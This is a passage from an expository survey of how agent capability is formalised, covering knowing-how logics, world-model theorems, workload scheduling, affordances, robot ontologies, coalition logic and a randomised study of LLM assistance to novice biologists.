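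An agent may also be able to do "one thing or another" without knowing which of the two will work. Suppose a robot has two grippers and knows that exactly one works, but not which. Either gripper would press a certain button if it worked. According to the definition, the robot can press the button with "the left gripper or the right one", but there is no particular gripper with which it can press it. The robot's ignorance doesn't matter if it may try both grippers. If it has only one attempt, it is no better placed than someone guessing between two digits.

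### One plan for every starting state

*A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang, 2015) treats "knows how" as a single operator. Two examples show why it shouldn't simply mean "can". A pianist with a broken arm still knows how to play, but can't play now. Someone may be able to win a lottery by happening to buy the right ticket, but they don't know how to win it, because they can't guarantee the result.

To handle the pianist, Wang makes the conditions explicit. $\mathcal{K}h(\psi,\varphi)$ means that the agent knows how to achieve $\varphi$ given $\psi$, so the pianist knows how to play given a healthy arm and a piano. To exclude lucky tickets, the operator requires a plan that can't fail:

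$$\mathcal{K}h(\psi,\varphi) \iff \exists \sigma\ \forall s \models \psi:\ \sigma \text{ is strongly executable at } s \text{ and always ends in } \varphi$$

Here $\sigma$ is a finite sequence of actions, and $s \models \psi$ means that $\psi$ holds in state $s$. A plan is strongly executable if each step is available however the earlier steps turn out. The states and actions form what Wang calls an ability map, which represents the agent's knowledge of what it can do and what might result.

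If $\psi$ describes everything the agent knows about its starting state, the agent knows how to reach a goal only if one plan works from every state it can't rule out. Wang gives the example of someone lost on a floor of a building who knows only that they are at one of several marked places. If moving right and then up leads to safety from all of them, the person knows how to reach safety. Wang also describes a doctor whose patient has a symptom with two possible causes. Treatment *a* followed by *b* cures one, and *b* followed by *a* cures the other, but the wrong order may kill the patient. The doctor would know how to cure the patient if they knew the cause, but doesn't know how given only the symptom.

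The robot is in the same position as the doctor. It knows how to open the safe given that the digit is 7, or given any other specific digit, but not given only that the safe is shut.

A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't respond to what the agent learns while carrying it out. If the robot has to read the digit from a card, "read the card, then dial 7" works for only one safe in ten. Wang's robot therefore doesn't know how to open the safe, whereas Moore's can open it by reading the card first. Goodwin's perceptive agent also needs a single controller for every starting state, but that controller may react to what the agent perceives. We could treat "dial the digit on the card" as one basic action so that Wang's robot knows how to open the safe, but then the logic couldn't represent how the robot uses the digit it reads.

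Another unusual feature of the operator, also noted in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023), is that its truth doesn't depend on the agent's current state. A chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to make a cake given the ingredients. Knowing how therefore resembles a general ability, with $\psi$ specifying the opportunity.

Know-how also combines. An agent that knows how to get from $p$ to $r$, and from $r$ to $q$, knows how to get from $p$ to $q` by joining the two plans. The empty plan also counts, so an agent knows how to achieve anything that the starting conditions already guarantee. This is harmless but uninformative, like Goodwin's example of a thermostat that is capable of a sunrise.

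*Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) shows that deciding whether a set of knowing-how claims could all be true is in the same complexity class as the corresponding problem for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

### Goals that change with capabilities

An agent that reasons about its own capabilities can take them into account when deciding what to aim for. Many agent programs keep separate records of beliefs, goals and intentions, where an intention is something the agent has committed to doing. Programmers introduced "capabilities" into one such system as reusable modules. *Agent Capabilities* (Padgham and Lambrix, 2000) formalizes the notion, adds it to the framework of beliefs, goals and intentions, and considers how it affects the agent's reasoning about its intentions.

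They define a "self-aware" agent as one that can modify its goals and intentions as its capabilities change. A delivery robot whose arm breaks could drop its intention to carry a parcel upstairs, then resume it after a repair. An agent without this ability might keep trying to carry the parcel, or keep making plans that depend on its arrival.

How strictly an agent's goals should be limited to its capabilities depends on what counts as a capability. If an agent could adopt only goals that it already knows a specific action for, the robot at the safe could never adopt the goal of opening it, and so would have no reason to look for the card that shows the digit. Moore's treatment of plans with several steps suggests a better rule, which lets an agent adopt a goal if it knows how to find out how to achieve it. Even this rule would exclude most research goals, because nobody knows in advance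 that the search will succeed.

### What success reveals about knowledge

Moore and Wang include knowledge in the definition of what an agent can do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead defines competence only by success, and proves that a sufficiently competent agent must have learned how its environment works.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy assigns a single action to each combination of history and goal. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

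For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. Richens and colleagues call $\delta$ the failure rate, but an agent with $\delta = 0$ may still fail often if even the best policy has a low chance of success.

Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate that we can work out from the agent's policy alone. For $n > 1$, the theorem guarantees that:

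$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Richens and colleagues call a full set of such estimates a world model, because it is enough to simulate the environment. If $P$ is 1/2 and the agent is optimal up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent only a hundredth as successful as the best possible one, if it stays that successful up to depth 5,001.

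The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pulling a sticky lever moves it 30% of the time. We give the agent 100 pulls and a goal it can satisfy in either of two ways: the lever moves at most $r$ times, or it moves more than $r$ times. A good agent aims for "more than 10" when $r$ is 10 and "at most 60" when $r$ is 60. An optimal agent switches at about 30, so we can infer the 30% from its policy without pulling the lever ourselves. A suboptimal agent may switch somewhat early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

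This argument needs only a small family of either-or goals, not every goal of depth $n$. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) weakens the requirement further, to goals that combine only two different sub-goals. It also extends the theorem to the harder settings in its title.

By contrast, an agent that cares only about the next step needs to know which action is most likely to lead to the state it wants, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not contain any information that narrows down the probabilities. A robot that always dials the right digit for a visible light could lack this information.

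They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees for these agents. The estimates were still accurate on average, and the mean error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, though a 20-state environment is much simpler than a real one such as a kitchen.

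Even where the theorem applies, an agent may know little about rare events. If $P$ is 0.001 and the agent is optimal up to depth 51, the bound allows an error of about 0.006, six times $P$. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing that a certain action occasionally causes a fire.

Richens and colleagues also qualify what they mean by "contain". The policy determines the probabilities, but the agent may not use them to plan, and the theorem doesn't establish what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Moore's agent can reason from its knowledge to a new plan, whereas the theorem requires only that somebody could extract the information by querying the policy.

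The original theorem doesn't cover the ten-digit safe. The robot can't see the digit, so it doesn't observe the whole state, and a wrong digit leaves the safe shut for good, so there are states from which the robot can never return.

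## How capability depends on circumstances, workload and tools

A robot that knows the right digit still can't open the safe if the safe is in another building or the robot's only arm is holding a door. Conditions like these matter in different ways. A kitchen robot's general ability to pour orange juice *consists in* having a working arm and a program that can control it. A bottle and a glass must be *present for it to use* that ability, and without them it keeps the ability but lacks the opportunity. Good lighting only *improves the result*, since the robot can still pour in dim light but spills more.

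To find out how a capability depends on something, we can take that thing away and see what the robot can still do. The result also depends on the success condition. Suppose the robot spills one glass in 20 in dim light and one in 100 in bright light. If the owner tolerates one spill in 10, the robot can do the job in either light, though it does better in bright light. If the owner tolerates only one in 50, the robot needs bright light to do the job.

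### Effort, skill and capacity

What an agent can do also depends on its other work. A web server may be able to deliver any page, but only a limited number of pages per second. *A Quantitative Model of Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (He and Ioerger) therefore defines capability for a whole set of tasks, each with a required quality and a deadline. An agent is capable of the set if there is a feasible schedule, one that completes every task on time without ever overloading the agent.

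The *workload* of a task, $f(t)$, is how much of its capacity the agent gives the task at time $t$. It can vary, since a turkey needs a lot of attention before it goes into the oven and very little afterwards. The agent's *maximum capacity*, $MC$, is the most it can give to all its tasks together at any moment. For a person this might be attention, and for a computer, processing power. *Effort* is workload added up over time:

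$$e = \int_{T_{start}}^{T_{end}} f(t)\,dt$$

More effort generally gives higher *quality*, $q = g(e)$. For a given quality the effort is fixed, so the agent can work hard for a short time or less hard for longer. There are limits to this, because most tasks need some minimum workload, and beyond a certain point extra workload doesn't help. *Skill*, $s$, divides the effort:

$$e = \frac{g^{-1}(q)}{s}$$

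An agent with twice the skill needs half the effort. If its skill is zero, no amount of effort is enough.

Suppose task $i$ can't start before time $r_i$ and is due at $d_i$. The agent is capable of the set if we can choose a start time, an end time and a workload for every task so that:

$$\int f_i(t)\,dt = \frac{g_i^{-1}(q_i)}{s_i}, \qquad r_i \le \text{start}_i,\quad \text{end}_i \le d_i, \qquad \sum_i f_i(t) \le MC \ \text{ at all times}$$

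### Capable of each task but not of both

He and Ioerger illustrate the definition with two secretaries. An expert can type a file in one hour with full attention, and a novice needs two. The file is due in two hours, and the boss also wants a summary of the financial news, which is on the radio for the first hour. The expert types at two-thirds of capacity while listening, and finishes the file in an hour and a half. If we set $MC$ to 1 and measure effort in hours of full attention, the sum is $\frac{2}{3} \times 1.5 = 1$, which is the effort the file requires.

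The novice is capable of typing the file on time, by giving it full attention for the whole two hours. The novice is also capable of listening to the news. But if the news takes up a third of the novice's capacity for an hour, the two tasks together need more effort than two hours can supply:

$$2 + \tfrac{1}{3} > 2$$

The novice can't do both tasks at once, however they divide their attention, because typing takes all of it and even an undemanding news programme would need some. An agent can therefore be capable of each of two tasks separately but not of both together. Under this definition, an agent capable of both together is always capable of each separately, because removing one task from a feasible schedule leaves a feasible schedule for the other.

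The novice could do both with 20 more minutes, or by the original deadline if the boss accepted a rougher copy that took only an hour and 40 minutes of full attention.

For an agent that is already working, He and Ioerger subtract the workload of any tasks it can't interrupt from its capacity, and let it reschedule the rest. Suppose the expert has agreed to type the file and follow the news, and the boss then brings a second file of the same length, also due in two hours. The total effort is now $1 + 1 + \frac{1}{3}$, so the expert isn't capable of typing the second file without dropping the news, although the expert's typing skill hasn't changed. Spare capacity, like the juice bottle, must be present for an agent to use an ability it already has, whereas skill and maximum capacity are part of the ability itself.

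Informally, He and Ioerger call an agent capable if it can *find* a feasible schedule, but their formal definition requires only that one exists. In their simulation, an agent received about 462 tasks in ten seconds. It accepted 117 when its scheduler could run tasks at the same time and adjust their workloads, and 64 when its scheduler ran them one at a time at a fixed workload. The agent's maximum capacity was the same in both cases, so with the simpler scheduler it turned down work it was capable of under the formal definition. Even the better scheduler may miss feasible schedules, because it tries only the highest and lowest workload for each task.

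Treating capacity as a single quantity is a more serious weakness, which He and Ioerger acknowledge. The one-armed robot may have enough processing power to hold a door and dial a digit at the same time, but each task needs an arm and it has only one.

### What the surroundings afford

What an agent can do with an object depends on how the object fits the agent's body. The psychologist James Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a child's knees are lower than an adult's, so the same seat may not suit both. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube. We therefore have to measure affordances relative to a particular animal. An agent can also lose an affordance without changing, just as a key stops opening a door after a locksmith changes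 the lock.

For Gibson, an affordance doesn't depend on what the animal needs or notices. A postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to post. A strong sheet of glass extending over the edge of a drop affords support, even though many crawling infants pat it and refuse to go further. By this standard, the safe presumably affords opening to any robot with a suitable arm, whether or not the robot knows the digit. Under the ontologists' definition, by contrast, a disposition becomes a capability only when somebody has an interest in it.

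Researchers have often looked for a critical point at which an action becomes possible, such as the narrowest doorway a person can walk through. Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, argue that there is usually no such point, because the same person sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same doorway. They fit a curve to the success rate instead:

$$P(\text{success at width } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

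Here $\Phi$ is the S-shaped cumulative normal curve, $\mu$ is the width at which the person succeeds half the time, and $\sigma$ measures how gradually the success rate rises with width. In the tests, success meant walking through without turning the shoulders. For a narrow-shouldered woman, $\mu$ was 46.6 cm, and for a broad-shouldered man it was 55.2 cm. On these curves, the woman would almost always succeed at a 50 cm doorway, and the man almost never would.

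The curve moves when the body changes. As one woman's pregnancy advanced, she needed wider gaps to squeeze through, but after the birth she could fit through narrower ones again. The curve also moves with practice. Among 178 infants walking downhill, walking experience accounted for 60% of the variation in the steepness they could manage, while age accounted for 41%. Which slopes an infant can walk down therefore depends on skill as well as size, so we can't work out what a robot can do in its surroundings from its body measurements alone.

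### Affordances in reinforcement learning

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned Gibson's idea into a definition for agents that learn from rewards. They begin with an *intent*, the outcome that an action is supposed to have. An intent $I_a$ gives, for each state $s$, the desired probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$. The action's true probabilities are $P(s' \mid s,a)$. The intent is satisfied in $s$ to degree $\epsilon$ if:

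$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} \big|I_a(s' \mid s) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big| \le \epsilon$$

An affordance is then a set of state-action pairs for which this holds. On a grid, for example, the set includes "move left" in every square except those beside the left-hand wall. The outcome doesn't have to be desirable, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to someone about to go to bed.

If the intent is to reach one particular state and the action does so with probability $p$, the left side of the formula is $1-p$. If a safe opens on 7, dialling 7 has a distance of 0 from the intent of opening it. Dialling a random digit has a distance of 0.9, so it counts as an affordance only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.9. At $\epsilon = 1$ every action satisfies every intent. What counts as an affordance therefore depends largely on the choice of $\epsilon$, much as the verdicts in Jaster's account depended on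 the required share of successes.

Considering only afforded actions leaves an agent with fewer to evaluate. In grid worlds where actions failed half the time, this made planning much faster, particularly on larger grids. But too strict an $\epsilon$ may exclude the only route to a goal. Khetarpal and colleagues found that agents with little data planned best with a moderately strict $\epsilon$, while those with more data did better if they considered more actions. The team also trained models to predict where a move would take an agent. For a longer move than any in training, the ordinary model predicted that the agent would pass through a wall. The model with affordances avoided this mistake by first ruling out moves that would achieve nothing.

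However, somebody has to supply the list of intents. In Gibson's example, a chimpanzee behind bars uses a stick to pull in a banana, and the stick affords this whether or not any chimpanzee has thought of it. Under the 2020 definition, the stick has this affordance only if "pull in the banana" is on the list. The 2025 paper *Cracking the Code of Action* partly automates the list. Its model, trained on images and text, proposes intents such as "click tab" and writes code that picks out the actions that would achieve them.

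Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to many tasks at once in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. A robot hand next to a block can pick it up, but the same movement from across the room grasps nothing. Picking up an uncovered block from close by works whether the task is to build a tower or clear the table, while putting one block inside another works only in tasks with hollow blocks of the right size. They call an affordance robust if, for every state and action in it, the chance of drawing a task in which the outcome differs too much from the intended one is at most some small $\delta$. A robust affordance is close to a general ability, since it requires success across most of a range of circumstances.

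They also prove that an agent that achieves such intents must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of the relevant actions but not of every action. An agent can be wrong about its affordances, though. In a block-stacking test with a perfect simulator and a limited search budget, wrong affordances still led to catastrophic failures because the robot never considered the moves it needed.

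### Matching robots with objects

A cook who can't find a pot's lid may cover the pot with a plate. In *A Formal Model of Affordances for Flexible Robotic Task Execution*, Beßler, Porzel and colleagues want robots to make similar substitutions by looking for anything that could cover the pot, not just a lid. Their ontology gives objects paired dispositions. For instance, a dishwasher has a disposition to clean cutlery, and dirty cutlery has a disposition to become clean. Two objects match if their dispositions serve the same task and the ontology doesn't rule out either object's role in it. A refrigerator matches pancake mix, which it can cool, but it doesn't match a stove.

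A match doesn't guarantee that two particular objects will work together. Beßler and colleagues check this in simulation by placing a cup, a plate or a spatula on a pot, moving a pellet towards the inside, and seeing whether it gets in. A match also doesn't mean that a given robot can use the objects, because that depends on capabilities that their theory leaves out.

Beßler and colleagues build on the work of Michael Turvey, who explained affordances in terms of the dispositions of things. *Perceiving Potentiality* develops a philosophical account in the same tradition. Anthony Chemero instead defines affordances as relations between an organism's abilities and features of its environment. For a robot, the choice between these accounts mostly affects how information is organized, as long as someone records both what the object is like and what the robot can do.

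Dussard, Sarthou and Clodic (2023), in *Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities*, infer a robot's capabilities from its components. A robot with a camera and object-tracking software can locate objects, and if it also has a hand, it can point at them. Removing the tracking software from the description removes both capabilities. The inference is for a robot in a neutral situation, so it doesn't account for whether an object is too heavy or the gripper is already full. They suggest defining an affordance by the robot's capability, the object's disposition and limits such as the maximum weight the robot can lift.

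*An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (Martorana, Tiddi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a robot can perform an action only if the object allows it and the robot has the matching capability. Preparing breakfast requires grasping, holding, placing, pouring, opening and closing. Tidying the kitchen afterwards requires all of these except pouring. The TIAGo robot has all six capabilities and can do both jobs. The HSR can tidy up but can't prepare breakfast because it can't pour. The UR3, a robotic arm, can pour the milk but can't open the cupboard to fetch it.

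These results depend on how complete the database is. Martorana and colleagues list the HSR as unable to pour because they knew of no report that it could, so some abilities listed as missing may only be unreported. The system also checks each action separately. It can show that TIAGo has every capability needed to serve breakfast, but not that TIAGo could serve it before everyone leaves for work, which is the kind of question He and Ioerger use schedules to answer.

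### When a tool becomes part of the agent

A tool can be part of a robot's capability, a condition for using it, or only an aid. If a screwdriver is bolted to the robot's wrist, having it is part of the robot's capability to drive screws. If the screwdriver hangs on a hook, the capability consists of the robot's grip and program, but the robot can use it only when the screwdriver is present. If the robot could turn the screw with its fingers, the screwdriver only makes the job quicker.

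Dussard and colleagues infer that a robot holding a screwdriver has the capability to drive screws. Rather than list the screwdriver among the robot's components, they propose a separate relation for things the robot is carrying. Gibson, in *The Meaningful Environment*, is more willing to count tools as part of the body. He describes a tool in use as a sort of extension of the hand that no longer belongs to the user's environment. Once the user puts it down, it is an ordinary object again. He concludes that the boundary between an animal and its environment can shift rather than being fixed at the skin.

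Whether a robot has a capability can depend on where we draw the boundary between the robot and its environment, as with the calculator. Suppose a robot is holding a screwdriver and has to drive in a screw, starting in any one of ten equally likely workshops. Only five of them have a screwdriver on the bench. If the screwdriver in its gripper counts as part of the robot, the robot has it wherever it starts. It is then capable of the task by Goodwin's definition, and its expected capability is 1. If the screwdriver counts as part of the robot's original surroundings, it stays behind. The robot then fails in the five workshops without a screwdriver, so it isn't capable of the task, and its expected capability is 1/2.

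"The robot is capable of driving a screw in any of these workshops" is neither true nor false until we decide whether the screwdriver is part of the robot. No further fact about the robot, the screwdriver or the workshops would settle that. We can avoid the problem by saying that the robot can do it *if it has a screwdriver*, which is true either way. But that isn't enough to decide whether to send the robot to a workshop without one.

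Gibson counts a tool as part of the body while it is in use. This rule suits his subject, perception, but works less well for listing what a robot can do, because the robot would lose a general ability every time it opened its gripper. A buyer should count the tools that come with the robot, since it will have them in every workshop, while someone deciding whether to leave it unattended in a particular workshop should also consider everything within its reach. The same choice about what to count arises for a language model, whose users may supply it with prompts and other programs.

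## How capability depends on other agents

Other agents can expand or reduce what a robot can do. A bystander who knows the safe's digit could tell it to the robot, and a guard could keep the robot away from the dial. If a safe has two locks on opposite sides of a room, and both must turn at the same moment, two robots may be able to open it although neither could alone.

### Who needs whom

In the early 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi and others proposed that agents with their own goals deal with one another because they depend on one another. Sichman, Conte and colleagues (1994), in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based On Dependence Networks*, used this idea to let programs reason about whom they need. Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, define it in terms of plans. Agent $i$ depends on agent $j$ for a goal $g$ if $i$ has the goal and at least one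 plan for it, can't carry out any of its plans alone, and has a plan $p$ with an action $a$ such that:

$$\text{achieves}(p,g) \land \text{needs}(p,a) \land \neg\text{can}(i,a) \land \text{can}(j,a)$$

A definition of capability can treat another agent's resources separately from its actions. Someone who needs a word translated into Portuguese can ask a bilingual colleague to translate it, or can borrow the colleague's dictionary. Borrowing the dictionary is usually the smaller favour, because the colleague can carry on working.

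Sichman (1998), in *DEPINT*, gives the example of a research laboratory. Researcher A studies multi-agent systems, B telecommunications and C signal processing. A can write a paper but can't typeset it in LaTeX, which B and C can both do. B has to review a paper on signal processing, which only C can assess, and C has to review one on telecommunications, which only B can assess. In this network, each arrow runs from an agent that needs an action to an agent that can perform it:

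$$\begin{aligned}
A &\xrightarrow{\ \text{typeset a paper}\ } B\\
A &\xrightarrow{\ \text{typeset a paper}\ } C\\
B &\xrightarrow{\ \text{assess a signal-processing paper}\ } C\\
C &\xrightarrow{\ \text{assess a telecommunications paper}\ } B
\end{aligned}$$

B and C can exchange reviews because each needs something from the other, but A has nothing to offer either of them. Sichman assumes that agents don't automatically help one another, so A may never get the paper typeset even though two colleagues could do it. However, A needs only one of them to agree, whereas B can turn only to C, a difference the arrows don't show.

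B and C also each want to review a paper on software engineering. Nobody in the laboratory can assess such a paper, so they have nobody to depend on and this goal adds no arrows. If a software engineer joined the laboratory, B and C would each gain an arrow and could achieve this goal with help, although neither of them had changed.

Informally, Sichman also counts an agent as dependent on anyone who could prevent it from reaching its goal, but the formula leaves such agents out. If C could delete B's review before B sent it, B would depend on C not to delete it, but no arrow would represent that dependence.

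### What a group can secure

In coalition logic, a group can achieve something only if it can do so whatever everyone else does, so possible interference by others limits what the group can achieve. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) explains why we can't work this out by considering agents one at a time. If one agent can make a room warmer and another can make it cooler, we can't tell from their separate abilities what happens when both act at once. Pauly therefore assigns an outcome to every combination of choices.

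Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, writes $[C]\varphi$ for "group $C$ can bring about $\varphi$ in the next step", which means:

$$\exists \sigma_C\ \forall \sigma_{\bar C}:\ \varphi \text{ holds in } o(\sigma_C,\sigma_{\bar C})$$

Here $\sigma_C$ is a joint strategy with one choice for each member of the group, $\sigma_{\bar C}$ contains everyone else's choices, and $o$ gives the outcome. The definition resembles Brown's, except that a group picks the option and the worlds differ in what the other agents do.

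It matters that "there is" comes before "for all". In one of Pauly's examples, three players move at once. Whatever players 1 and 3 do, player 2 has a move that leads to a particular outcome, but the move needed depends on what player 1 does. Player 2 therefore can't secure the outcome alone. Players 1 and 2 can secure it together, because once they have settled player 1's move, player 2 has a move that works whatever player 3 does.

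Separate groups can always combine what they can do. Logicians call this *superadditivity*:

$$[C]\varphi \land [D]\psi \rightarrow [C \cup D](\varphi \land \psi) \qquad \text{if } C \text{ and } D \text{ share no members}$$

If one robot can make sure that the window is shut and another can make sure that the lights are off, the two together can make sure of both. This property, called superadditivity, implies that a group never loses power by gaining members, as *Beyond Ability* (2026) proves. Pauly argued that superadditivity and a few other conditions describe exactly the powers that groups can have in games of this kind. In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini found exceptions to this claim among infinite models.

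Li and Ju (2024), in *A minimal coalition logic*, object to superadditivity because two groups can't always perform their actions together. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a doorway wide enough for only one. Each can go through, but they can't both do so at once. A defender of superadditivity can redescribe the actions as *trying* to go through. Then both robots can act, but neither can guarantee that it will get through, since the other might block the doorway. This saves the principle, but it means a robot has fewer abilities whenever another robot is close enough to get in its way.

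Superadditivity gives the least that a group can do, and a group can often do more. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, describe a game in which a result follows only if two players' moves match. Suppose two robots have to lift a table without tipping it, and each can lift its end either now or in a minute:

| | Robot 2 lifts now | Robot 2 lifts in a minute |
|---|---|---|
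| **Robot 1 lifts now** | Level | Tips |
| **Robot 1 lifts in a minute** | Tips | Level |

Neither robot can secure a level lift alone. Whether a robot lifts now or waits, the table tips if the other does the opposite. The pair can secure a level lift, because the table stays level if both lift now. Neither robot alone can make sure that the table tips, either. An agent may therefore be unable to secure a result even though no other agent can prevent it.

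Alur and colleagues extend the idea to any number of steps. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), $\langle\!\langle A \rangle\!\rangle \Diamond \varphi$ means that group $A$ has a joint strategy that eventually makes $\varphi$ true, whatever the other agents do. The diamond here means "eventually", not "possibly". A strategy specifies each member's action after every possible history. According to *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017), coalition logic is essentially the part of ATL that concerns only the next step.

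Engineers can use ATL to distinguish two meanings of "this processor can read the memory". The weaker meaning is that the processor will get to read it if all the other processors cooperate. The stronger is that it can get to read it whatever the others do, so they can't block it for ever.

In another of their examples, a train needs a controller's permission to enter a crossing. The controller can keep the train out forever by refusing every request, so the train can't guarantee its entry alone. The controller can't make the train enter either, but together they can get it in. Now suppose the controller must eventually grant a request if the train keeps asking. The train can then guarantee its entry by asking again after each refusal. It has gained this ability even though only the limits on the controller have changed.

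### What each member knows

The two robots can lift the table only if they choose the same moment. Hawke points out in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that coalition logic and ATL assume they can agree on one. He gives the example of two generals whose armies are camped on different hills above a fortress. They will win if they attack together, and neither can win alone. In coalition logic they can secure victory, because a joint strategy guarantees it. But if they can't communicate and haven't agreed on a time, they can win only by luck.

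Each general knows of many plans that would work, such as attacking together at dawn or at noon. Knowing of a plan that works may be enough for a single agent, but members of a group also have to choose the same plan.

Hawke therefore defines a second kind of joint ability, for pairs that can't communicate. Each agent knows the shared goal and can rely on the other to avoid any move that would make it impossible. Suppose the robots' goal is to lift the table level *now*. Waiting would make this impossible, so each can expect the other to lift now, and they can achieve the goal. If their goal is only to lift the table level at either time, neither move is ruled out, so they can't be sure of succeeding. The pair can therefore achieve the stricter goal but not the easier one, even though achieving the stricter goal would also achieve the easier one. Superadditivity also fails for this kind of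 ability.

Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people often coordinate by picking whatever stands out. For example, two people who had to lift a table without talking would probably both lift immediately, because "now" is the obvious choice. Hawke deliberately leaves this kind of coordination out of the logic. That is reasonable for a theory of what a pair can guarantee, but the theory probably underestimates what people can do together, and perhaps what robots with the same program can do.

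Agents can also lack knowledge of their surroundings. In the basic version of ATL, every player sees the whole state, including the safe's digit. Alur and colleagues also consider strategies that depend only on what a player has observed. This restriction, like Goodwin's test of perceptiveness, rules out dialling a digit that the robot can't see.

Suppose one robot can read the digit with its camera but has no arm, and another has an arm but no camera. Neither can open the safe alone. However good each is at its own part of the job, they can open it together only if the robot with the camera can signal the digit to the other, which then dials it.

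Limiting strategies in this way makes it much harder to work out what players can achieve. If every player sees everything, the time needed to check whether a group can achieve a goal grows only in proportion to the size of the game. If a single player sees only part of the state, the time can grow exponentially. For a group whose members see different parts, Alur and colleagues report that no program can give the right answer for every game. In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge instead add statements about knowledge to ATL.

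### Dividing the work

Another way to decide whether a group can do something is to divide the job into parts and check that somebody can do each part. Sichman and Demazeau call a plan feasible if, for every action it needs, at least one agent in the society can perform that action:

$$\forall a\ \big(\text{needs}(p,a) \rightarrow \exists i\ \text{can}(i,a)\big)$$

They also require a similar condition for resources. This is easy to check, and it works well for the researchers' paper, because one person can write it and another can typeset it afterwards. It works less well for the table. If "lift the table level" is a single action, neither robot can perform it, so the plan counts as infeasible even though the pair can carry it out. If we divide it into "lift the left end" and "lift the right end", the plan counts as feasible, but it would also count as feasible if the robots lifted their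 ends an hour apart. A plan in this scheme is a sequence of actions, which can't represent the requirement that two actions happen at the same time.

The definition can also overstate what a group can do. If two actions are due at the same time and the same member is the only one who can perform either, the group will miss a deadline, as He and Ioerger's novice secretary does, even though every action has someone who can perform it. The definition also doesn't cover whether anyone outside the group could interfere, or whether the robot with the camera can pass the digit to the robot with the arm.

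We could instead treat the whole group as one agent in Goodwin's sense, with all the members' arms as its effectors. The two robots would then be capable of lifting the table level, because a single controller could move all the arms at the right moment. But this removes the generals' problem, because the controller determines what every arm does. Treating the robots as one agent is fair if they run from one computer, but if they have to coordinate by radio, it assumes that the radio works.

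Software agents increasingly divide work by calling on one another's services. Agent2Agent is a standard for communication between agents, and the Model Context Protocol gives them access to tools and data. *Capability Internet* (Wen, Li and Wu, 2026) proposes a network built on such standards, in which a capability is an operation that a provider offers under stated conditions. It separates the *description* of a capability, which lists its inputs, preconditions and effects, from its *instances*, which record who can currently provide it and how busy they are. This distinction resembles the one between a general ability and the opportunity to use it.

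In their main example, an agent coordinates the response to a wildfire. It gets a satellite image, has another service find the edge of the fire, combines the result with weather and terrain data, and has other services assess the risk and predict how the fire will spread. It then sends out crews and equipment. It may have none of these skills itself. If the service that finds the edge of the fire goes offline, the coordinator can switch to another that matches the same description and keep any earlier results that are still usable. The coordinator's capabilities therefore change from hour to hour, even if its own program stays the same.

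Wen and colleagues' scheme fills some gaps in Sichman and Demazeau's definition. It checks that each step produces what the next one needs, that parallel steps don't compete for the same resource, and that the coordinator has the authority to send out crews. However, when a provider registers a capability, the network checks who published the description and whether it has the right form. These checks don't establish that the provider can do what it describes. Live instances carry records of quality, which should help once a service has a history. Wen and colleagues set out only a plan for evaluating the network, so it is too early to say how well it would work.

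### What a user can do with a model

People often say that a user could do something dangerous or useful with a language model. This is a claim about two agents, the user and the model, but the usual evidence for it is the model's score on a set of test questions, which measures only the model.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested how people perform when they can use a language model. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour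 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid accurately and keeping cells alive, and three of them formed a core sequence that modelled the main steps in producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. People with models did somewhat better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. They also tended to get further through each task before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

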